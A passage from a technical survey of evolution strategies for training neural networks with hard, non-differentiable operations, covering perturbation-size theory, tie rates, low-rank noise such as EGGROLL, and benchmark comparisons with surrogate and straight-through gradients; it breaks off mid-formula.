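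Recreating the noise takes time because every worker has to rebuild the perturbations of the entire generation, not just its own. Salimans and colleagues reduced this time by having each worker fill a large block of memory with random numbers at the start and then read each perturbation from a random position in it. The perturbations overlap slightly, so they are not fully independent, but this caused no problems in their experiments. The update took only a small fraction of the total time with up to 1,440 workers. Sarkar and colleagues use a generator that can produce any part of the noise on demand, so the noise doesn't have to be stored.

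The computation becomes a serious burden with larger populations. In one of the larger digit-recognition settings that Lenc and colleagues tried, with 500,000 weights and 50,000 offspring, each worker would have had to generate 25 billion random numbers per generation. They instead had each worker compute an update from its own offspring alone and send it to a central machine, which averaged the updates. Every worker then had to send a full-length vector again, but it generated only its own share of the noise, and training ran considerably faster. Each worker also ranked only its own offspring, which had surprisingly little effect on the final accuracy.

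## What theory says about perturbation size and number of offspring

Whether an evolution strategy learns anything depends largely on the perturbation size σ and the number of offspring per generation. The theory on both is fairly precise, but much of it assumes that fitness changes smoothly near the current weights, which is doubtful for a network with non-differentiable operations.

### Noise too small to reach a threshold

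With the one-weight gate back at $\mu = -0.3$ and $\sigma$ now set to 0.05, the threshold is six standard deviations away, so about one offspring in a billion opens the gate. In any realistic generation, all the offspring score 0 and the estimated gradient is exactly zero. The smoothed objective still has a slope of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ at this point, and the estimator is still correct on average, but only because of the one-in-a-billion offspring, which would contribute a value of about 120.

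More noise helps, up to a point. For a gate whose weight lies a distance $D$ below the threshold, the slope is $\varphi(D/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is largest when $\sigma = D$. For $D = 0.3$, the slope is 0.81 with $\sigma = 0.3$ and 0.13 with $\sigma = 3$. The best perturbation size is therefore about the distance to the threshold, which is not known in advance and differs from gate to gate.

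Ties are less of a problem in a network with many weights, because the noise moves all of them at once and a tie breaks if just one weight crosses a rounding threshold in a way that changes the score. Le measured how often ties occur in a classifier with 1,538 weights attached to GPT-2, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. One version of the classifier rounded its weights to 8-bit integers with a grid spacing of 0.01, another kept only the sign of each weight, and a third left them unrounded. The table gives the share of antithetic pairs whose two scores were identical to the last bit.

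| Perturbation size | 8-bit weights | Signs only | No rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 99.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| $2\times10^{-2}$ | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |

A perturbation size of $10^{-3}$, a tenth of the grid spacing, removed almost all the ties, presumably because some of the 1,538 weights always lay close to a rounding boundary. Each figure comes from a single run, and the transition depends on the grid and on where the weights lie. Breaking the ties also doesn't guarantee learning. The signs-only classifier had few ties at the larger perturbation sizes, but it stayed near chance when Le trained it with a tuned method that uses one antithetic pair per step.

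### Scores that come in coarse steps

Ties also occur when the network is smooth but the score is coarse. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study language models scored by the share of questions they answer correctly. With $B$ questions in a batch there are only $B+1$ possible scores, so the two members of an antithetic pair tie with probability

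$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}},$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two members' right and wrong answers. The formula comes from a normal approximation. On each question the difference between the two members is −1, 0 or 1, with variance $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$. Over the batch the variance is $B$ times as large, and $q$ is the height of the matching bell curve at zero.

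Cho and Han checked the formula on grade-school maths problems with three Qwen2.5 models, using 200 pairs in each of 12 settings. The formula was off by 0.02 on average. The measured tie rate ranged from 12.5%, for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 32 questions, to 49.5%, for one with 7 billion weights and 4 questions. If the pairs are independent, all $N$ tie with probability $q^N$, so even at the highest measured rate, a generation with five pairs has only a 3% chance of being wasted.

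The formula also implies that ties become more common as training succeeds, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks. With 16 questions and $\rho = 0.6$, the tie rate is about 22% at 50% accuracy and about 51% at 95% accuracy. Larger batches offset this increase.

Many implementations normalize score differences by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which makes training with small populations worse. With two pairs, this always gives +1 and −1, so a gap of one question moves the weights as far as a gap of ten. Cho and Han trained three model sizes on two tasks with two pairs per step, and accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. Without this normalization, none collapsed and five improved. Ranking also discards the size of the differences, so it should carry a similar risk with very few offspring. Sarkar and colleagues, who train an integer language model with much larger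 populations, score each pair +1 or −1 according to which member did better, and 0 for a tie, so tied pairs add nothing to the update.

### Small, critical and large noise

At a fixed $\sigma$, offspring lie farther from the current weights as the number of weights $d$ grows. A vector of $d$ standard normal numbers has a length very close to $\sqrt d$, so nearly all offspring lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the current weights. Tiny changes to each weight can therefore add up to a large distance. With a million weights and $\sigma = 0.01$, the distance is 10.

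Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average update changes behaviour around $\sigma \approx d^{-1/2}$, where a typical perturbation has length about 1. They assume that the fitness has a continuous gradient within some fixed radius of the current weights, grows no faster than a polynomial, and has a gradient at the current weights that stays bounded as $d$ increases.

- **Small noise.** If σ shrinks faster than $d^{-1/2}$, the average update converges to the ordinary gradient $\nabla f(\mu)$. The error is of order $(\sigma\sqrt d)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for smoother gradients.
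- **Critical noise.** If σ stays proportional to $d^{-1/2}$, third and higher odd derivatives of the fitness also contribute, so the update no longer matches the gradient.
- **Large noise.** If σ shrinks more slowly than $d^{-1/2}$, there are smooth cubic functions on which the update grows without limit as $d$ increases.

A simple cubic shows all three cases. Let $f(w) = \tfrac12 w_1\lVert w\rVert^2$, whose true gradient at the origin is zero. Offspring of a network at the origin have $\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx \sigma^2 d$, so across them $f$ is approximately linear in $w_1$ with slope $\sigma^2 d/2$. The exact slope of the smoothed objective at the origin is $\sigma^2(d+2)/2$. With a million weights, this is about 0.005 at $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, 0.5 at $10^{-3}$ and 50 at $10^{-2}$.

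### Small noise and hard operations

The small-noise result means that an evolution strategy does on average what gradient descent does. This is good for ordinary networks but a problem for hard operations. The gate at −0.3 has a gradient of zero, so an update that converges to the gradient converges to zero. The theorem allows the fitness to have jumps, but only outside the region that the offspring explore. An evolution strategy can learn across a jump only if the noise is large enough for some offspring to cross it, and the guarantee of agreement with the gradient then no longer applies.

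The smoothness assumption that Sarkar and colleagues consider mild looks demanding for a wide layer of thresholds. In a layer with 4,096 inputs of size about 1 and 4,096 threshold units, weights of typical size 1/64 give each unit a summed input of typical size about 1. At the critical noise level for this layer, $\sigma = 1/4096$, the noise changes each summed input by only about 1/64. Few units are that close to their thresholds, but in a layer this wide about 20 of them still flip for any given input. The shortest weight change that flips some unit has a length of roughly $5\times10^{-6}$, and this length shrinks as the layer gets wider, so no fixed radius around the weights stays free of jumps unless most flips leave the score unchanged.

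If a wide layer has many gates and each flip changes the score a little, the fitness resembles a staircase with many small steps. The scores of offspring that cross several steps can be used to estimate its overall slope, so noise too small to flip one particular gate far from its threshold may still be enough to train the layer. A single decision with a large effect, such as whether to keep the one memory entry that an answer depends on, requires noise large enough to flip that decision.

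### When every offspring is worse than the parent

Noise well above the critical level can work too. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic. They used 30 offspring and $\sigma = 0.001$, about 80 times $d^{-1/2}$. This is consistent with the large-noise theorem, which shows only that the update diverges on some functions.

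Partway through training, every offspring scored below the unperturbed parent, and on Sudoku the gap grew to several standard deviations. The parent still kept improving. With σ at $10^{-4}$ or $2.5\times10^{-4}$, some offspring beat the parent, but training made much less progress.

This is partly because the offspring all lie at almost the same distance from the parent. Near a good solution the fitness curves downwards, which lowers an offspring's score more the farther it lies from the parent. At nearly equal distances, all offspring lose about the same amount, and subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss. The remaining differences come mostly from the slope and grow with σ. At a very small σ they are too small to distinguish from the noise in the scores. To test this, Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 noise directions at several perturbation sizes. Scores at large and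 small sizes were positively correlated in most cases, even where every large perturbation did worse than the parent. Checking whether any offspring beats the parent is therefore a poor test of whether σ is too large.

### How many offspring a gradient estimate needs

Suppose that the noise is small enough, and the network smooth enough, for the fitness to be roughly linear across the offspring. An antithetic pair with noise $v$ then contributes $v\,(v\cdot g)$, where $g$ is the true gradient. On average this equals $g$. But $v$ typically has a component of size 1 along $g$ and one of size $\sqrt{d-1}$ at right angles to it, and all of the latter is error, which only averaging can reduce. For an $m\times n$ weight matrix and $N$ independent directions, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the expected squared error as

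$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = \frac{mn+1}{N}.$$

*An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) independently reaches the same result and shows that other kinds of noise hardly change it. If each noise entry is +1 or −1 instead of being drawn from a normal distribution, $mn+1$ becomes $mn-1$.

According to the formula, gradient estimates are poor for large matrices. The table compares a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a language model, with a module of 4,000 weights. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

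| Weights | Directions | Relative squared error | Approximate cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 | 1,048,576 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Antithetic pairs require two evaluations per direction, so a single update of the matrix in the top row takes more than two million evaluations. An equally good estimate for the small module takes 500. This is a strong argument for using an evolution strategy only on the non-differentiable part of a network, if that part is small, and leaving the other weights fixed or training them by backpropagation.

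The formula is roughly a best case for a network with hard operations. In the linear case, all the variation in the scores comes from the slope, whereas jumps, curvature and noisy evaluation add variation without making the slope steeper.

A cosine of 0.24 still allows progress. If the fitness curves equally in all directions, the best step along such an estimate gains about $0.24^2$, or 6%, of what the best step along the exact gradient gains. Many less accurate steps can also replace a few accurate ones. Cho and Han show that, for a fixed total number of pairs and a learning rate proportional to the number of pairs per generation, the average movement and the accumulated noise are the same whether training takes many small generations or a few large ones. The result assumes a continuous score and applies only while the weights stay in a region where the gradient barely changes. Within those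 limits, progress depends on the total number of evaluations, and the main advantage of a large generation is that it can run in parallel.

### The effective-dimension reply

Fine-tuning works with far fewer offspring than the formula alone would suggest. Dailey and colleagues use $N = 30$ offspring for $d$ = 7 billion weights, and calculate that the part of the update perpendicular to the gradient is $\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ times as long as the part along it, or about 15,000 times. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), which also fine-tunes language models with very small populations, notes that earlier work used 10,000 or more offspring for models with millions of weights or fewer. It suggests that small populations may be enough because language models have low intrinsic dimension, but leaves the question open.

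The argument rests on the fact that sideways movement does harm only where the fitness curves. Suppose that the fitness curves equally in $k$ directions, which include the gradient, and is flat in the other $d-k$. Errors in the flat directions then cost nothing. The error that matters is $(k+1)/N$, and the best step gains a fraction

$$\frac{N}{N+k+1}$$

of what an exact gradient step would gain. With 30 directions and $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 3%. If all 7 billion directions curved equally, it would be about four billionths. The total number of weights drops out, and $k$, the effective dimension, determines how many offspring the search needs.

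The settings used by Dailey and colleagues show how averaging lets the parent improve while its offspring get worse. Each offspring lies at a distance of about 84 from the parent, while the update, with their learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, has a length of only about 8. The harm from curvature grows with the square of the length, so it is only about 1/120 as large for the update as for an offspring. Yet the update can move up to half as far along the gradient as a typical offspring. A step of normal update length towards only the best of the 30 offspring also improved the model, but less than the weighted average did.

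Hübotter and colleagues point to one source of low effective dimension. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so noise at right angles to all the inputs in a batch leaves the layer's output unchanged. If a batch sends 16 input vectors into a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, at most 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 directions can affect the output, out of almost 17 million. This holds even if non-differentiable operations follow the layer. But in a language model every token supplies an input vector, and a few thousand tokens are enough to remove the strict limit. The inputs may still vary much more along some directions than others, so Hübotter and colleagues put more noise along the directions in which the inputs are strongest, and this aligned their estimates better with the backpropagation gradient. Their derivation assumes that everything after the layer is differentiable, so it's unclear how much the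 method would help in a network with many thresholds.

The effective-dimension argument seems right, but it is mainly an explanation after the fact. Nobody measures $k$ before choosing the number of offspring, and the most striking successes with small populations come from models already trained with backpropagation. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch, a population of two did far worse than larger ones. The update also moves the weights a long way at random along directions that are flat for the current task, and these directions may matter for the model's other abilities.

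### Low-rank noise

Even when a large population would give a good estimate, running it can be slow. With ordinary noise every offspring has its own version of every weight matrix, and a GPU has to fetch each one from memory. EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduce, avoids this by building the noise for an $m\times n$ matrix from two thin matrices:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^\top,$$

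where $A$ is $m\times r$, $B$ is $n\times r$, and their entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The rank $r$ is often just 1. Every row of $E$ is then a multiple of the same vector. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-one noise takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The rest of the algorithm is an ordinary evolution strategy. If $M$ is the current matrix and $f_i = f(M + \sigma E_i)$ is the score of offspring $i$, the update is

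$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N E_i f_i .$$

The update itself need not have low rank, because a sum of $N$ matrices of rank $r$ can have any rank up to $Nr$, limited by the matrix dimensions. With 4,096 or more offspring, rank-one noise can produce a full-rank update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

EGGROLL is fast because it never has to build the perturbed matrix. For an input $x$,

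$$(M + \sigma E)x = Mx + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}\,A\,(B^\top x).$$

All offspring share $M$, so the GPU can process their inputs together in one large matrix multiplication and add a small correction for each. An H100 GPU can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With dense noise and a single input per offspring, it has less than one operation to do per byte, so it spends most of its time idle while data is fetched. In a layer of width 8,192, EGGROLL needs a batch of 352 inputs to keep the processor fully busy, even if every input belongs to a different offspring, compared with 324 without noise. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed of plain inference, and trains billion-weight models with large populations about a hundred times faster than dense noise does.

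The advantage shrinks when each offspring processes hundreds of inputs, because the dense noise is then fetched once and reused for all of them. For a module of a few thousand weights, dense noise takes up little memory anyway.

### What low rank costs

One would expect such restricted noise to give much worse estimates. Kaya and Hashemi show that it hardly does for wide matrices. With rank $r$, the factor $mn+1$ in the error formula becomes

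$$mn + 1 + \frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}.$$

At a width of 4,096, rank-one noise raises the squared error by 0.098%. The increase is larger for small matrices, at about 6% for a 63 × 63 matrix and 26% for a 16 × 16 one. In 16 × 16 blocks taken from the attention layers of a small language model, the measured increase was 26.4%, compared with the predicted 25.7%.

Low rank also introduces a bias, which more offspring cannot remove. The update multiplies each score by $E$, as the log-derivative identity prescribes for Gaussian noise. Low-rank noise has a different distribution, so the identity doesn't strictly hold. Kaya and Hashemi work out the average update exactly by splitting the fitness into waves, each with a matrix $T$ that sets its direction and frequency. Smoothing weakens a wave's whole gradient by a single factor. The mismatch then multiplies the part along each singular direction of $T$ by

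$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2 s^2/r},$$

where $s$ is the singular value, the wave's frequency in that direction. High frequencies lose more than low ones, which tilts the update away from the gradient of the smoothed objective. Kaya and Hashemi prove that the result may not be the gradient of any function at all. Only noise with no preferred direction in weight space rules this out for every fitness function, and low-rank noise does not qualify.

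The tilt can even make an optimum unstable. Kaya and Hashemi construct a sum of cosines of a 2 × 2 matrix that has a strict local maximum at zero, both before and after smoothing. With rank one and $\sigma = 1$, the average update pushes the weights away from the maximum along one direction, whereas with rank two it pulls them back.

This danger seems remote in practice for smooth networks. The bias is zero when the fitness is quadratic, and otherwise shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2/r$ when σ is small. The counterexample uses $\sigma = 1$, whereas the main language-model runs by Kaya and Hashemi use 0.001. In their tests on transformer blocks, the average update had a cosine of about 0.98 with the backpropagation gradient at every rank from one to eight. Rank eight gave no reproducible gain in reward over rank one and took 12–25% longer per iteration. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut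 the mean reward by 70–100%, so σ is more worth tuning than the rank.

This evidence applies less well to hard operations, because a jump contains waves of every frequency and a quadratic describes it poorly. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the bias falls in proportion to $1/r$ for any bounded fitness, including fitness with jumps, but their result doesn't give the size of the bias at rank one.

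Low-rank noise also changes which thresholds the offspring cross. With rank-one noise $E = ab^\top$, the summed input of unit $i$ shifts by $\sigma a_i (b\cdot x)$, a product of two random numbers. If both are Gaussian, shifts of more than three standard deviations happen about 2% of the time, against 0.3% for dense Gaussian noise, so offspring cross distant thresholds more often. But every unit in the layer shares the factor $b\cdot x$, so for a given input some offspring will cross many thresholds at once and others hardly any. The theory does not show whether this helps or hurts.

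### One evaluation per direction

Antithetic pairs spend two evaluations on each direction. Kaya and Hashemi replace them with a leave-one-out baseline in a variant called LOO-ROLL. Each direction gets a single evaluation, and the algorithm subtracts the average score of all the other offspring:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i\,\big(f_i - \bar f_{-i}\big), \qquad \bar f_{-i} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} f_j .$$

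The baseline leaves out the offspring's own score so that it stays independent of that offspring's noise and adds no bias.

For the gate at $\mu = -0.5$ with $\sigma = 1$, suppose the four noise values are 0.8, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.1. Only the first offspring opens the gate. Subtracting the average of the other three scores from each offspring's score gives 1 for the first and −1/3 for each of the rest. The estimate is (0.8 − 0.2/3 + 0.3/3 + 1.1/3)/4 = 0.3, close to the true slope of 0.352. As with antithetic pairs, adding 100 to every score leaves the estimate unchanged, but the four evaluations now cover four directions instead of two.

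For the same number of evaluations, LOO-ROLL has about half the squared error of antithetic pairs. Kaya and Hashemi measured reductions of 49–50% in transformer blocks, and their language models usually reached higher accuracy in the same running time. The gain depends on having enough offspring to estimate the baseline well. With only two evaluations, LOO-ROLL has no advantage over a single antithetic pair. Using the same batch of data for all offspring also matters more in LOO-ROLL, because with antithetic pairs the difficulty of a batch cancels within each pair.

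## Controlled experiments on networks with hard operations

Theory gives few firm predictions for networks whose fitness changes discontinuously, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that train the same network with different methods. In these experiments, evolution strategies train small networks containing thresholds, rounding and argmax, often to good accuracy. In the few direct tests on supervised tasks, however, surrogate and straight-through gradients did better or reached the same result with far less computation. Evolution strategies matched or beat gradient-based workarounds in two cases that are awkward for gradients: models that must choose a whole tree or graph, and spiking networks that control simulated robots.

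### Five small image classifiers

Le ran the broadest comparison, on five image classifiers that each contain a different hard operation:

- A spiking network with 128 hidden neurons receives a handwritten digit for 15 time steps. At each step a neuron keeps 95% of its voltage and adds its input. If the total reaches 1, it fires and resets to zero. The output neuron that fires most often gives the answer.
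- An 8-bit network rounds the weights and biases of its middle layer to multiples of 0.01.
- A staircase network has activations that take only a few evenly spaced values.
- An attention network picks one of eight slots by argmax. It classifies small pictures of clothing instead of digits.
- A routing network sends each image to one of four experts and sorts digits and clothing into 20 classes.

Le built this benchmark to test PolyStep, a method that learns from scores alone but chooses its offspring differently from an evolution strategy. PolyStep divides the numbers it is searching over into blocks of eight. For each block it tries nine evenly spread directions in a random orientation and leaves all the other blocks unchanged. If the step along direction $u_v$ gives loss $C_v$, the block then moves along the weighted average

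$$D = \sum_v p_v u_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{-C_v/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\tau}},$$

where a low temperature $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the best directions. A block with a single weight has only two directions, up and down. For the gate at −0.3, a step of 0.5 upwards opens it and gives a loss of 0, while the same step downwards gives a loss of 1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so $D$ is 0.76 upwards. If both steps gave the same loss, the gate would stay where it was.

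Because each offspring differs from the parent in only one block, any change in its score must come from that block. An evolution strategy perturbs all the weights at once, so it has to average out the effects of the other weights. However, PolyStep needs more evaluations per update as the number of searched values grows. Le limits the evaluations by searching a fixed random subspace. The spiking network has about 102,000 weights and biases, but the search adjusts only 4,338 values, which takes 4,887 evaluations per update.

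The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the spiking network's results over five random seeds. OpenAI-ES is the method of Salimans and colleagues, and MeZO is a related method that uses one antithetic pair per update.

| Method | Updates | Evaluations | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyStep | 3,180 | 15.54 million | 93.0 ± 0.2% |
| OpenAI-ES | 485,645 | 15.54 million | 79.6 ± 5.2% |
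| CMA-ES | 64,684 | 15.54 million | 77.1 ± 13.3% |
| EGGROLL | 485,645 | 15.54 million | 55.3 ± 8.3% |
| MeZO | 3,180 | 6,360 | 55.4 ± 13.3% |
| Random search | 3,179 | 3,180 | 16.4 ± 4.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so all the evolution strategies learned a good deal through thresholds that pass no gradient. PolyStep was the most accurate on every seed, although OpenAI-ES and CMA-ES improved faster per evaluation early in training. MeZO and random search had a tiny fraction of the evaluations, so their results are not fairly comparable with the others. EGGROLL searched a different subspace from the rest, so its score is also hard to interpret.

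Le also measured how much the loss changes when a network crosses a single threshold. In the spiking network, 69% of the crossings left the loss exactly the same, and the median change among the rest was $4\times10^{-7}$. In the routing network, every crossing changed the loss, and the median change was $1.2\times10^{-3}$, about 3,000 times as large. The measured networks came from relaxed training, so the values may differ in networks that learned from scores.

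### How the budget changes the ranking

A comparison can give methods equal numbers of updates, equal numbers of evaluations or equal running time, and Le shows that the choice affects which method wins. Under a "step-based" budget, each population method gets 32 evaluations for every PolyStep update, even though PolyStep uses thousands. Under an equal-evaluation budget, all methods evaluate the same number of candidates. The table compares PolyStep with OpenAI-ES under both budgets. The last column shows results for Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, applied to a relaxed version of each network.

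| Network | Evaluations by PolyStep | PolyStep | OpenAI-ES, step-based | OpenAI-ES, equal evaluations | Adam, relaxed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 15.5 million | 93.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 86.3% |
| 8-bit weights | 38.4 million | 97.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Staircase | 19.7 million | 94.3% | 86.2% | 88.9% | 97.5% |
| Argmax attention | 42.0 million | 86.41% | 80.7% | 86.95% | 88.6% |
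| Expert routing | 100.6 million | 90.49% | 82.6% | 90.52% | – |

The step-based column shows accuracy on validation images, and the other columns show accuracy on test images. Where Le compared the two, they differed by less than a percentage point. For attention and routing, the PolyStep and equal-evaluation figures are based on three seeds instead of five.

With the same number of evaluations, OpenAI-ES beat PolyStep on argmax attention on all three seeds and matched it on expert routing. PolyStep's apparent lead of several points on these networks came from using more than 400 times as many evaluations. OpenAI-ES also took about a fifth of PolyStep's running time on both networks, although other jobs were sharing the GPU.

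For the equal-evaluation runs on attention and routing, Le raised the OpenAI-ES population from 32 to 2,048 and retuned the learning rate. In shorter runs on the routing network with a population of 2,048, the learning rate chosen for 32 offspring gave 60.2%, while a rate ten times larger gave 87.0%.

On the other three networks, OpenAI-ES kept a population of 32. Its settings were chosen in trial runs that used 0.5% of the final evaluations, whereas PolyStep's trial runs were a third as long as its final training. The evolution strategies on these networks reached their best validation accuracy within the first quarter of their budget, and in some cases within the first 0.2%, then levelled off or got worse, as one would expect from settings chosen for short runs. The 13-point gap on the spiking network may therefore be partly due to tuning. A run with a large, retuned population would be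 the obvious check.

Another experiment suggests that PolyStep's accuracy does not come from its formula for weighting directions. Le trained the spiking network with four weighting rules on the same offspring, over ten seeds and 10 million evaluations each. Rank-based weights averaged 78.4% accuracy, moving towards the best direction alone 75.9%, PolyStep's own rule 74.5%, and weights proportional to the raw losses 72.0%. Standard deviations were around 10 points, and PolyStep's rule did not differ significantly from any of the others.

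All four rules fell well short of the 93% accuracy in the main experiment, which used larger batches, a different set of directions, and orientations biased towards the previous move. The step-size schedule can matter far more than the weighting rule. In a single-seed test, shrinking the steps over time lowered the main configuration's accuracy from 92.8% to 68.0%.

### Limits of the benchmark

For the Adam column, Le trained and tested networks with smooth spikes, smooth attention, smooth activations or unrounded weights, so the column does not test surrogate or straight-through gradients. On three of the four networks, Adam was 0.8 to 3.2 points more accurate than PolyStep in the five-seed averages. On the spiking network, Adam averaged 86.3% with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and changing the steepness of the smooth spike moved the result by 20 points. PolyStep's win over Adam there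 shows only that this particular relaxation trained unreliably, because Le did not train the hard network with surrogate gradients.

The statistical evidence is also weak. With five paired seeds, the smallest p-value that Le's test can produce is 0.0625, even if one method wins on every seed. One of the five seeds was also used for tuning. The images are small, and digit recognition is easy enough that most methods can do reasonably well.

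PolyStep performed poorly on larger models. A transformer with 4.2 million weights, trained from scratch to classify film reviews as positive or negative, scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. This result comes from a single run, and Le did not identify the cause of the failure.

On the same task, Le had more success training only the small classifier on top of GPT-2, the setup used for the earlier measurements of tied offspring. When the classifier's weights were rounded to 8 bits, Adam's gradient was exactly zero and its accuracy was 49.8%. MeZO reached 67.3%, PolyStep 67.1% and EGGROLL 65.8%, each with 500,000 evaluations. Without the rounding, Adam reached 81.6%, while EGGROLL reached 63.7%, MeZO 62.6% and PolyStep 51.2%. Score-based methods can therefore train through a rounding step that stops backpropagation completely. They did no better without the rounding, which suggests that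 most of their shortfall against Adam's 81.6% comes from learning from scores with this many evaluations, and little from the hard operation.

### Surrogate gradients on the same spiking network

In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) ran the surrogate-gradient comparison that Le's benchmark lacks. Their network has 64 hidden spiking neurons and about 149,000 weights. It classifies handwritten digits recorded by a sensor that outputs brightness changes as events, so the input already consists of spikes. They used the log-likelihood of the correct digit as fitness and ran three seeds per method.

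| Method | Mean test accuracy | Individual seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient | 94.0% | 94.4, 93.9, 93.9 |
| Evolution strategy, dense noise | 76.2% | 80.7, 78.6, 69.3 |
| EGGROLL, rank 1 | 78.8% | 79.3, 78.1, 78.9 |
| EGGROLL, rank 2 | 72.3% | 79.2, 79.3, 58.4 |
| EGGROLL, rank 4 | 79.2% | 79.9, 79.0, 78.7 |
| EGGROLL, rank 8 | 72.8% | 79.8, 69.9, 68.7 |

The surrogate gradient was about 15 points better than the best evolution strategy and varied less between seeds. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap to a small computing budget, which allowed only 100 generations. More training might narrow the gap considerably, so the result is better evidence of which method learns faster than of how well each would eventually perform.

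The results for individual seeds also show that the means are a poor guide to the best rank. The best run in every row of evolution strategies reached 79–81%, and the means differ mostly because some runs ended 10 or 20 points lower. With three seeds per rank, differences in the number of bad runs could easily be due to chance. EGGROLL with rank 1 took 3.4 seconds per generation, compared with 13.0 for dense noise, but part of the speedup comes from batching, because the dense version evaluated its offspring one after another.

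### A case where evolution did better

Surrogate gradients can be wrong in direction as well as size, as *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) confirms in a calculation for a network with two hidden layers. These errors could be more harmful in recurrent networks, where the approximation is repeated at every time step.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Connectivity for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches on recurrent spiking networks that control simulated walking and hopping robots. Their method does not adjust weights. Each possible connection is either present or absent, with a probability $\rho$ that the algorithm learns. To make an offspring, it draws every connection at random according to these probabilities. After scoring $N$ offspring, it applies

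$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i - \rho)\,R_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is 1 if offspring $i$ had the connection and 0 if not, and $R_i$ is its score. Connections that are common among high scorers become more likely. The finished network keeps every connection whose probability is above one half.

The method of Wang and colleagues is a natural evolution strategy that samples each parameter $\theta$ from a Bernoulli distribution with probability $\rho$ instead of from a Gaussian. The log-derivative of this distribution is $(\theta-\rho)/(\rho(1-\rho))$, and its Fisher information is $1/(\rho(1-\rho))$. Dividing the log-derivative by the Fisher information gives $\theta-\rho$, so the update follows the natural gradient exactly, although Wang and colleagues introduce the scaling to match the step to the variance.

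On all three robots, the evolved networks earned higher rewards than networks trained with surrogate gradients or with an ordinary evolution strategy on 32-bit weights. On the hardest task, a humanoid with 17 joints to control, Wang and colleagues tried three surrogate functions with several settings each, and the evolved network beat all of them. They made the running times comparable by using 1,000 generations for evolution and 250,000 gradient steps for the surrogate.

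The experiment can't show that the surrogate gradient caused the gradient runs to do worse. A robot's reward has no derivative with respect to the network's actions, so those runs needed PPO, a policy-gradient method, as well as the surrogate, and either could have limited their performance. The evolved network also had fixed excitatory and inhibitory neurons and on-off connections, while the other had continuous weights. With three seeds per method, the result is best taken as evidence that evolution is competitive when the task already requires learning from rewards.

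### Adding scores to straight-through gradients

A fair test on quantized networks needs a straight-through baseline, but the estimator has many versions. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, prove that a large class of them train the weights in almost the same way as the plain version. This requires adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate with simple gradient descent, but not with Adam. A comparison with plain straight-through training therefore covers most of the alternatives, at least for rounded weights.

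*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* compared a score-based method with the straight-through estimator on a small digit classifier with 7,960 weights and biases, rounding the weights to 2 bits. The score-based method averaged between 1 and 7,960 antithetic pairs per step. Its estimate is the same as that of a fixed-σ evolution strategy, except that the noise is uniform instead of Gaussian. With enough pairs, it reached a lower training loss than straight-through but took orders of magnitude more computation. With few pairs, it did much worse.

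Straight-through training and evolution strategies both rely on smoothing, but straight-through training smooths each rounding operation separately, while an evolution strategy smooths the whole network at once. If we add uniform noise one grid step wide to a number before rounding it, the average result is the original number. The slope of that average is therefore exactly 1, which is the derivative that the plain straight-through estimator uses. The same reasoning suggests setting the evolution strategy's perturbation size to the standard deviation of that noise, about 0.29 grid steps.

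The paper's own method, FOGZO, uses the straight-through gradient as a hint about where to look. Let $\hat g$ be that gradient scaled to length 1, $u$ a random noise vector and $s$ a random sign. FOGZO evaluates one antithetic pair along

$$v = \sqrt{\beta}\,s\,\hat g + \sqrt{1-\beta}\,u$$

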